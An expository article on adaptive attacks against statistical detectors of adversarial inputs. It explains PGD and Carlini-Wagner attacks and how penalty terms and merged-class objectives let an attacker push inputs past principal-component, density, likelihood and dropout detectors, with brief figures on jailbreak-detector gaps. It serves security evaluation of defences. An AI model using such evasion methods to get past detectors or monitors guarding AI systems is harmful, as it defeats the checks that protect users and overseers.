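# Adaptive attacks on statistical detectors of adversarial inputs

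## Detectors that test whether an input looks natural

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, a program changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label. The problem is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists early instances from 1988 and, for spam filters, from 2004. It credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to produce such inputs against neural networks.

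*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recounts that, after most attempts to build classifiers that label altered inputs correctly had failed, researchers turned to the more modest aim of detecting and refusing those inputs. Statistical detectors are one family of such defences. They compute a number from an input, or from a batch of inputs, and flag the input or batch when that number is unusual for natural inputs. A natural input is one made without any intent to mislead the model, such as a test-set image or an ordinary user's text. This approach is appealing because the detector needs only a good description of ordinary inputs, not the right answer. Its value depends on whether an attacker who knows about the check can bring the number back into the ordinary range while still fooling the model.

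### How an attacker finds the change

The attacker starts from a natural input x and produces an altered version x′. Some rule must limit how x′ can differ from x, since otherwise replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as an attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the usual rule as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

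Work on images mostly uses three distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which can stay small even when many pixels change slightly. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these perfectly measures what people see as similar. In some fields the size of the change hardly matters. For example, an attacker who modifies malware needs it to keep working as malware, however much of the file changes.

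The budget is the maximum change an attack may make to an input, and distortion is the size of the change it actually makes, usually measured in L2. A researcher can fix the budget and count how often the attack succeeds, or require success and measure the distortion. Each approach has its own standard attack, and both attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. The loss is high when the classifier's output is far from the correct label. Training lowers it by changing the network's weights, while the attacker raises it by changing the input. The gradient gives the direction to change every pixel at once.

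Projected gradient descent (PGD) works inside a fixed budget. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. Under L∞ this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.

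In symbols, with y the correct label, L the loss and Π the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

(It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) A search of this kind can get stuck at a poor solution, so attackers restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times for individual images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better.

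The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the nearest input that works. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the squared term is the L2 distortion, ℓ is a misclassification loss and c is a constant. For a target label t that the attacker has chosen,

ℓ(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The Z values are logits, the raw scores that a network gives each label before converting them to probabilities. While another label has the highest logit, ℓ is positive, and reducing it moves the input towards the target label. Once the target's logit leads by the margin κ, ℓ stops falling and the attack can only reduce the distance. With κ at zero, the attack finds an input just across the decision boundary, while a larger κ produces one that the network confidently misclassifies.

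The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification relative to distance. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If it is too large, the search prioritizes misclassification and does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though less efficiently.

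Their preference for logits over probabilities matters to anyone who wants to add further terms to the sum. Near the original image, small changes to the input barely affect the target's probability, but near the decision boundary they affect it sharply. For one loss built on probabilities, the average gradient was about half a million times larger near the boundary than near the original image, so no single value of c could suit the whole search.

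### The detector as a hypothesis test

The detector tests the null hypothesis that an input is natural. It computes a test statistic s(x), a single number, and flags the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. If low values are suspicious, as with a likelihood, the statistic can be negated to fit this form.

Defenders can set the threshold τ without seeing any attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. The defender collects scores for a calibration set of harmless prompts, picks a tolerable error rate α, and sets τ so that a share α of those scores lies above it. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it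 flags. Lowering τ raises both rates.

*CT0* (2026), which presents a transformer model for cybersecurity, illustrates the trade-off between catching harmful requests and flagging harmless ones. In a test with 2,000 harmful adversarial requests and 210 harmless ones, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones (14 requests) at a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised these rates to 95.5% and 16.2% (34 requests). The score comes from a trained screening model and does not measure naturalness, but thresholds work the same way for both kinds of score.

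Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it was 0.966 for the model in the example.

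A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless, because the area includes false positive rates that no defender would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector on jailbreaks that attach a suffix to a harmful request. Against one family of these attacks, it reached an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold meant for 5% false positives. The attack scores sat in a narrow band just under the threshold, so detection jumped to 100% when the measured false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 advice to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole curve, therefore still holds up well.

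The false positive rate also depends on which natural inputs are tested, because a statistical detector treats an input as natural if it resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues set the same detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, it wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model.

### Why rare attacks force a high threshold

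Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of which are adversarial. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the adversarial inputs. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 natural inputs, so fewer than 1% of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

This result tends to surprise people who know the detector's accuracy, and overlooking it is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through it for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is an installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every one of those records would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% at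 the same false positive rate reduces the genuine share only to about 58%, because the share depends far more on the number of false alarms than on the detection rate.

In the example of a million inputs, a defender who wants half of the flags to be real needs a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. False positives do less harm when a flag asks a user to try again than when it closes an account. But in either case, the need to limit them pushes the defender towards a high threshold, far out in the tail of the natural scores. This helps the attacker, because an adversarial example can look unusual and still get through as long as its score stays below the threshold.

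### What the statistic measures

Designers have tried many statistics. A detector can check whether an input puts unusual weight on the low-ranked principal components, which are the directions along which a set of images varies, ranked by how much. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a detector can also measure the differences between neighbours and flag an image that is rougher than photographs normally are. Another approach is to estimate the density of natural examples around an input and treat a low value as suspicious. Some detectors judge a whole batch by its distance from a reference set of natural inputs, often using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based measure of how much the distributions of two sets of samples differ. Detectors for text commonly use perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model and is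 higher for a jumble of characters than for fluent prose.

Some of these detectors use the raw input. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that computes 51 features of the image from its frequencies, gradients, edges and texture, as well as from MMD, without access to the classifier's internals. Other detectors use the internal features of a neural network. The argument for internal features is that a network's later layers capture what an image shows better than the pixel values do, so oddities invisible in the pixels might appear there. *AEGIS* (2026) names two well-known measures of this type, the Mahalanobis distance (a distance that allows for how the features vary together) and local intrinsic dimensionality, and adds that their performance often declines on deeper networks and complex data.

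For the attacker the problem has the same form either way. The altered input x′ has to satisfy three conditions together:

- D(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget;
- the model errs on x′ as the attacker intends;
- s(x′) ≤ τ, so the detector lets x′ through.

If the detector uses internal features, then s(x′) = g(h(x′)), where h is the part of the network that computes the features and g turns them into a score. The network is differentiable, so if g is too, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, just as for the classification loss. If the detector uses pixels directly, h is the identity. Text makes the search harder because words are discrete and an attacker cannot change one slightly. Against a batch detector, the attacker must find a set of inputs instead of one. The same three conditions still apply in these cases,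 and an attack success rate that ignores the detector's condition only measures how well the attack works on an undefended model.

Attackers began optimizing for natural-looking inputs early on. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradient descent within a maximum distance to attack classifiers of malicious PDF files, and added a term that rewarded resemblance to legitimate samples. There was no separate detector to evade. They added the term because the attacker's own estimate of the classifier might be wrong in regions with little data.

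### How much the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner, building on Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three attackers by what they know of the detector.

The unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge" in their terms) can attack the classifier but does not know that a detector is also in use. This attacker runs an ordinary attack, and some of the resulting inputs may evade the detector by chance.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its trained parameters nor the exact training data. The attacker can train a substitute on similar data and craft inputs that fool it. These inputs often fool the original detector too, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, a property known as transferability.

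The fully informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") has the detector's parameters as well, and can compute the statistic and its gradient for any candidate input.

NIST's more general terms, white-box, gray-box and black-box, describe how much an attacker knows about the whole system, and white-box includes knowledge of the defences. The two sets of terms do not match exactly, because an attacker can know every weight of the classifier and still be unaware of the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to target it, so both partly and fully informed attackers can mount one.

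Testing a detector against an attacker who doesn't know about it can show that the detector fails, but not that it is robust. Tehabsim and colleagues ran published jailbreaks without adapting them and still found large gaps. Carlini and colleagues call passing such a test "an absolute bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this clear in their 2017 paper and discourage others from citing it to support such tests.

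A claim of security has to be tested against a fully informed attacker for two reasons. The first is Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle permits some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both requirements, while a detector's trained parameters do much worse, because replacing them means retraining and an attack developed on a substitute model may also work on the original. The second reason is that full knowledge gives the worst case. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, grants that attackers are unlikely to learn a classifier's exact parameters, but still assumes a fully informed attacker because this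 puts an upper bound on the damage.

A fair objection is that real attackers are seldom so sophisticated. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. A detector that stops only such attackers may well be worth running. But its record against them depends on habits that they can change once the detector starts to hinder them, and that record cannot be used to estimate how often a deliberate search for an input that passes would succeed.

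## What looking natural can mean

A claim that adversarial inputs look natural to a detector can mean any of four things:

1. Each input's test statistic falls on the accepted side of the threshold.
2. Over many adversarial inputs, the test statistic has the same distribution as over natural inputs.
3. The adversarial inputs themselves have the same distribution as natural inputs.
4. A person who sees the inputs finds them ordinary.

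An attacker needs only the first to get past a detector that judges inputs one at a time. That guarantees little, as a simplified example shows. Suppose every natural input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector treats the list as a point and measures its distance from the centre, where all the numbers are zero. For natural inputs, this distance stays close to √3,072, or about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the detector flags any distance above 57.1, its false positive rate is about 1%.

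An attacker whose inputs all lie 50 units from the centre passes this test every time. But the chance that a natural input lies that close is less than one in a trillion, so a defender who adds a lower limit on distance will catch the whole attack. The attacker has moved the inputs too far from the threshold, making them more average than natural inputs.

The attacker can give the inputs the natural spread of distances, after which no test of distance alone can tell the two groups apart. But an input at a natural distance could still have all of that distance in one number and zeros in the other 3,071, which no natural input does. Inputs that look natural individually may also look unnatural as a set, for instance if they are all copies of one another. If the attacker matched the natural distribution in full, the model would err only as often as it does on natural inputs, and the attack would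 achieve nothing. The attacker therefore aims to match only the parts of the distribution that the detector measures.

Whether an input looks natural to a person is a separate question from whether its statistics are normal. With images, the attacker usually satisfies a human viewer by keeping to a small perturbation budget, since a picture that differs imperceptibly from a photograph looks ordinary whatever its statistics are. With text, a passage can score as fluent even when no reader can make sense of it.

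Real attacks can also pass a detector's threshold without matching the distribution of natural images. Against a detector based on kernel density estimates, Carlini and Wagner pushed each adversarial input's score above the median for natural images. The detector accepts these inputs, but their scores are distributed differently from those of natural images, half of which fall below the median.

### Three premises

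The case for statistical detection rests on three premises:

- Adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than natural inputs.
- The difference shows in a statistic that the defender can compute.
- The attacker cannot remove the difference and still fool the model.

The first premise is hard to deny, because if a model errs on nearly all of one set of inputs and on few of another, the two sets cannot have the same distribution. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a stronger version, in which attacks push inputs off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the thin region that real images occupy among all possible arrays of pixels. The premise does not depend on this stronger version, since a collection of genuine photographs that the model misreads would also differ in distribution from ordinary photographs.

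A defender can establish the second premise for a given attack by running the attack and comparing the statistics. The third premise covers every input an attacker might choose, so experiments on existing attacks cannot establish it. A single counterexample can refute it for a particular statistic, as happened with one of the first detectors.

### The principal-component detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built their best detector on principal components. It subtracts the average training image from the input and expresses the result as a coefficient for each component, ranked from highest variance to lowest. It then divides each coefficient by that component's standard deviation, a step called whitening, which puts all the components on the same scale. The test statistic is the variance of the coefficients at the end of the ranking:

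z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀx,  s(x) = Var(z_k, …, z_d)

Here x is the input after the subtraction, the columns of U are the components, Σ holds their variances, and k marks where the tail begins. For MNIST the tail runs from the 700th coefficient to the 784th, and for CIFAR-10 from the 2,500th to the 3,072nd.

Against an attack that takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, the detector had an AUC of 1 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Against an attack that takes many smaller steps, it had an AUC of 1 on MNIST and about 0.92 to 0.93 on the other two. On MNIST, the statistic for every image from the one-step attack was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the mean for natural images.

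Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to defeat their own detector. They added two terms to the attacker's loss that grow without limit as the statistic nears one standard deviation above or below the natural mean, so that overshooting the natural range would also make an attack fail. Under these constraints, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

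This was a more serious test than most detectors received at the time, but it shows only that one search failed. The constraint was also much stricter than the detector required. If the statistic followed a bell curve, a band of one standard deviation on either side would exclude about a third of natural images. And a logarithmic term is undefined outside its band, so a search that steps outside has no usable gradient to guide it back. The two authors expected later attacks to get around each of their detectors and suggested combining several.

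Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the border of each image. These pixels are almost always exactly zero because the makers of MNIST placed each digit in the middle of a larger blank grid. The last 74 principal components lie mostly on those pixels and together carry less than 10^−30 of the variance in the training images. Attacks that aren't constrained to keep the border at zero leave slightly positive values there.

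Whitening magnifies those traces enormously because it divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of its component. A coefficient whose component carries 10^−30 of the variance is magnified 10^15 times more than one whose component carries all of it. Those 74 components also supply most of the 85 or so coefficients that the MNIST detector uses. The detector had detected a real difference, but it came from how people had assembled the dataset, and an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border unchanged.

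On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. They used their own minimum-distortion attack, while the earlier AUC of 0.93 came from attacks that made cruder changes. The second premise therefore held for some attacks on CIFAR-10 but not for a stronger one.

To refute the third premise directly, Carlini and Wagner allowed their attack to change only the first k components of an MNIST image. It still fooled the classifier, and the detector did not flag the results. The statistic depends only on the late coefficients, which the attack leaves unchanged, so it has the same value for each adversarial image as for the original. Its distribution over a set of such images is therefore also the same as over the originals, and no threshold, one-sided or two-sided, would help the detector tell them apart.

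### Does the restriction make attacks harder?

An attack that must leave the late components unchanged might still need to distort the image much more, if adversarial examples mostly exploit those components. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) built a defence on this idea in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They project each image onto its first few components and train the classifier on those alone, so changes to the other components have no effect.

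Their reasoning is clearest for a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and decides by its sign. The smallest change to x that reaches the decision boundary is along w and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A component that varies little can influence the score only if it has a large weight, roughly in proportion to 1/√λ, where λ is the component's variance. Large weights help an attacker because they turn small changes to the input into large changes in the score. Removing the low-variance components loses a little information but stops the attacker from using the directions in which small changes affect the score most.

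Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew the projection and included it in the gradient calculation. They reported that the defence roughly doubled the resources the attacker needed overall and increased the modification needed by a factor of up to five, but they did not claim that it solved the problem. In most cases the classifier lost between 0.5 and 2 percentage points of accuracy on natural inputs.

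Carlini and Wagner trained 26 MNIST classifiers of this kind, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to attack kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. So the effect is real, but these were small, fully connected networks, which treat pixels as an unordered list. Even with no defence, almost any ordinary convolutional network, which is built to use the layout of an image, was more accurate and harder to fool.

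A second experiment removed this difference in architecture. The program reduced each image to its first components, turned the result back into an image and gave that to a convolutional network. The network never received the later components, so attacks could only work through the first ones. Even so, fooling it took no more distortion than fooling a network trained on the original images. At least for convolutional networks on MNIST, then, adversarial examples do not depend on the later components, which the detector examines.

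### Does natural mean likely?

The late components of MNIST were a narrow thing to measure. A more principled detector would learn the whole distribution of natural images and ask how likely a new image is under it. PixelDefend, which Song, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes this approach. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a likelihood for the whole image, and PixelDefend ranks this against the likelihoods of N training images:

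p = (1 + number of training images no more likely than the input) / (N + 1)

A small p means that nearly all the training images are more likely than the input, and the detector treats the input as suspicious. For natural images the rank is about equally likely to fall anywhere, so their values of p should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a set of adversarial images all had p close to 1, each image would pass the test individually, but the set would be clearly unnatural.

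Images unlike a model's training data may not get low likelihoods, so a detector that flags only low likelihood can miss them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that can compute an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image.

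| Training images | Score on new images of the same kind | Score on foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

In the first row, the gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model's density for a house number is therefore about 2^3,300 times its density for a picture of the kind it was trained on. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. By contrast, a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers.

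Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN, the kind of model that PixelDefend uses. A test that flags only unlikely images would miss the house numbers. Several studies have found that these likelihoods depend heavily on low-level features and on how simple an image is. An attacker might therefore offset a perturbation that makes an image rougher by smoothing the image elsewhere.

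### Density and typicality

The Gaussian example suggests how a likely input can be an unnatural one. The density at a point x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is greatest at the centre. A typical sample lies about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about e^1,536, or 10^667. Even so, samples never land near the centre, because there is almost no room there. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r^3,071, and the probability of landing in it is proportional to

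r^3,071 · exp(−r²/2)

This peaks at r = √3,071, or about 55.4. If the centre is a uniformly grey picture, that picture is the densest point, but samples from the distribution look like noise and never like plain grey.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether inputs lie in the region where samples actually fall, known as the typical set. For a batch of M inputs the statistic is

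| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. The absolute value makes the test two-sided, so it flags a batch that is too likely as well as one that is too unlikely. The threshold comes from repeated random samples of held-out natural images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. An attacker who maximised likelihood would risk being flagged too, but could avoid this by aiming for the average likelihood instead of the highest, just as the attacker in the Gaussian example could return to a distance of 55.4.

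Some images unlike a model's training data have an average likelihood even though no attacker has altered them. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing. Even with batches of 25, the typicality test flagged only 1% of letter batches and 5% of clothing batches. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images as a group were closer to the expected likelihood than new faces were.

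A deeper objection, made by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that whether an input is typical depends on which feature the defender measures. In the Gaussian example, the centre point is very atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is zero. Conversely, a point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at a typical distance from the centre, exactly √3,072 units, but the average of its coordinates is about 55 standard deviations from the value expected for natural inputs.

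Li and colleagues point out that density also depends on how the defender represents the data. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no level is denser than another. If a program stores the square of each brightness value instead, the pictures stay the same, but the density becomes 1/(2√y), where y is the stored value, and is highest for the darkest pixels.

On their account, a detector needs the ratio of the input's probability under some other source to its probability under the natural one. This ratio does not depend on how the data are stored, but it cannot be computed from the density of natural inputs alone. They give a one-dimensional example in which natural inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the natural inputs treats −3 and 3 as equally suspicious, although foreign inputs are far more common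 at 3. A model centred far to the left describes natural inputs badly but separates the two groups better. The problem is worse against an adaptive attacker, who chooses the other distribution after studying the detector.

Better generative models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues scored images with a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. The model was reasonably good at spotting photographs of plants and animals from outside ImageNet, but it failed badly on close-ups of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

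Researchers also disagree about why the likelihoods are misleading. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the problem to the typical set. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, note that other researchers blame errors in the models' estimates instead. The cause matters to a defender because better training might correct estimation errors but would not move a distribution's densest point into its typical set.

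Most proposed repairs still require the attacker to match very little. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reviews five of these repairs, including typicality, and points out that each bases its decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

Bomatter and colleagues look beyond the likelihood. Their model maps an image back to the random noise from which it would have generated that image. If the image is natural and the model is accurate, the noise should consist of thousands of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which is enough to run two statistical tests on a single image. The first checks whether the values follow a Gaussian distribution, which would catch the point whose coordinates all equal 1. The second checks whether nearby values are correlated, which would catch values that follow a Gaussian distribution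 but appear in sorted order. The detector flags an image if either result is unusual for natural images.

In their main experiments, Bomatter and colleagues use images from other datasets and synthetic corruptions, so the results do not show how well the test would work against an attacker who optimises images to pass it. The attacker would have to satisfy two conditions at once, but could compute gradients through the model for both. Bomatter and colleagues describe these as necessary conditions for an image to be natural and accept that no single test can detect every form of dependence. An image that meets both conditions can still differ from natural images in ways that neither measures.

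## Adding the detector's score to the attacker's objective

To get past the principal-component detector, Carlini and Wagner only had to leave part of each image alone. Most test statistics depend on the whole input, so the attacker has to keep them under control during the search. The usual way is to add a penalty term, which grows when the detector would flag the input, to the quantity that the attack minimises:

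‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + p(x′) ),  where p(x′) = max( s(x′) − m, 0 )

The squared distortion and the misclassification loss ℓ come from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The penalty p is new. It depends on the detector's test statistic s and the attacker's target for it, m. Lowering s lowers the total until s reaches m, where the penalty becomes zero and the search can return to reducing the distortion. Unlike Hendrycks and Gimpel's logarithmic terms, this penalty is defined for every input, so the search can start from an image that the detector flags.

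Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. A few failed against an ordinary attack. The rest failed against attacks that used a loss suited to each detector, and finding that loss took most of the effort.

### Density in feature space

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two of the ten detectors. The first asks how close an image lies to the training images of the class that the network has assigned to it. It measures closeness in the network's last hidden layer, just before the logits. Write φ(x) for the values in that layer, t for the assigned label and X_t for the training images with that label. The kernel density estimate is

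KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ_(u in X_t) exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(u)‖² / σ² )

A training image u adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are very close to those of x, and almost nothing if they are far apart. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as far. The detector flags an image if its density is below a threshold. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an attack pushes an image across the decision boundary but not into the region where images of the new class normally lie.

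Carlini and Wagner's penalty uses the negative logarithm of the density:

p(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

They set m to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. They write m as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

Without the logarithm, the search would often have nothing to follow. Suppose that even the nearest training image is so far away that the exponent is −50. Its contribution to the density is then about 2 × 10^−22, and small changes to the image barely alter it. The negative logarithm is at least 50 and falls steadily as the features approach the training images. Its gradient with respect to the features is

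(2/σ²) · ( φ(x′) − weighted average of the φ(u) )

with the largest weights on the nearest training images. Each step downhill thus pulls the features towards nearby natural images of the target class, and the chain rule turns that pull into changes to pixels.

The attack runs in two phases. The first is the ordinary attack, which finds an image that the classifier gets wrong but the detector usually flags. The second starts from that image and minimises the full sum, including the penalty. Using two phases lets the attacker choose one value of c for causing the error and another for evading the detector. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

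On MNIST, the attack produced images that the detector accepted, but the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing something wrong with the digits. This figure probably overstates the distortion needed to evade detection, because the attack aimed for the median density of natural images. A detector with its threshold there would flag half of all natural images, while one set for 1% false positives would accept much lower densities.

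On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner did not need to add the detector's score to the objective. They ran their ordinary L2 attack, and 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. An image with a higher density than an accepted original must also be accepted, so a detector that passes 99% of originals would pass at least 79% of these adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues had reported a lower density for 92.4% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, but they used the L0 version of the attack, which changes fewer pixels by larger amounts.

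*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) later reported an AUC of 0.953 for the same detector on CIFAR-10 against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, using a different network. So the detector can work on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it didn't help against one who did. With the penalty added to the attacker's objective, nearly all the adversarial images had densities above the training median.

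*Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) also used this penalty and found that it lowered the density detector's AUC to nearly 0.5, the level of random guessing. We would expect about this result if the attack stops as soon as the penalty reaches zero. An image whose score equals the natural median looks more suspicious than half of the natural images, so the AUC is 0.5 even if every adversarial image has that same score.

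### Treating detection as an extra class

Several of the ten detectors are networks trained on both natural and adversarial images. Their score is a logit Z_D, which is positive when the detector judges an image adversarial. For these, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function G. If the classifier has N labels, G has N + 1, and the extra one means "detected":

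- for an ordinary label i, G_i(x) = Z_i(x), the classifier's own logit;
- for the extra label, G_(N+1)(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x).

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. The extra label, "detected", scores 12 and wins if Z_D is 0.2, but scores only 8 if Z_D is −0.2, in which case G returns the classifier's answer. The attacker can run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G. The target label must score higher than both the other labels and "detected", so any input that succeeds against G fools both the classifier and the detector.

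Many other functions would give the same label the highest score. G could give the extra label a score of a million when the detector flags the input and zero otherwise, but then the gradient would not show how to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner multiplied by the highest logit to keep the extra score on the same scale as the others and to make G mostly linear. Otherwise no single value of c would suit the whole search, which is also why they had preferred logits to probabilities in their original attack.

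With G, the attack succeeded every time against a detector that was a separate network and took the pixels as input. Mean distortion on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A more elaborate detector, which used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, raised mean distortion on CIFAR-10 by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

An attacker can beat some defences without a special objective function. One of the ten defences blurred each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it, which undid 80% of ordinary low-confidence attacks. But blurring is a convolution, so the attacker can treat it as one more layer at the front of the network and attack the combined network. Doing this did not increase the mean distortion.

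### When the obvious penalty fails

Feinman and colleagues' second detector measures how much the classifier's answer depends on chance. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in the network, and keeps it on when classifying. The detector runs the same image through the network L times, with different units off each time, and computes

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ F_r(x) ‖²

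where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. U is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the classes. It is zero when all the runs agree exactly, and the detector flags an image when U is too high.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of natural images. If every run assigns probability 1 to a single label, and a share q of the runs give one label while the rest give another, U equals 2q(1 − q). A single run that differs from the other 29 gives 0.064, more than three times the threshold. Several runs are likely to differ from the rest on an adversarial image near the decision boundary. The detector caught 75% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

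The first adaptive attack reused the extra-class idea, with (1 + U(x) − τ) · max_j Z_j(x) as the score for "detected". With this function, "detected" has the highest score exactly when U exceeds the threshold τ. The attack still failed, and the detector caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to scale. U depends on probabilities, not logits, so no constant c worked and gradient descent rarely found a solution.

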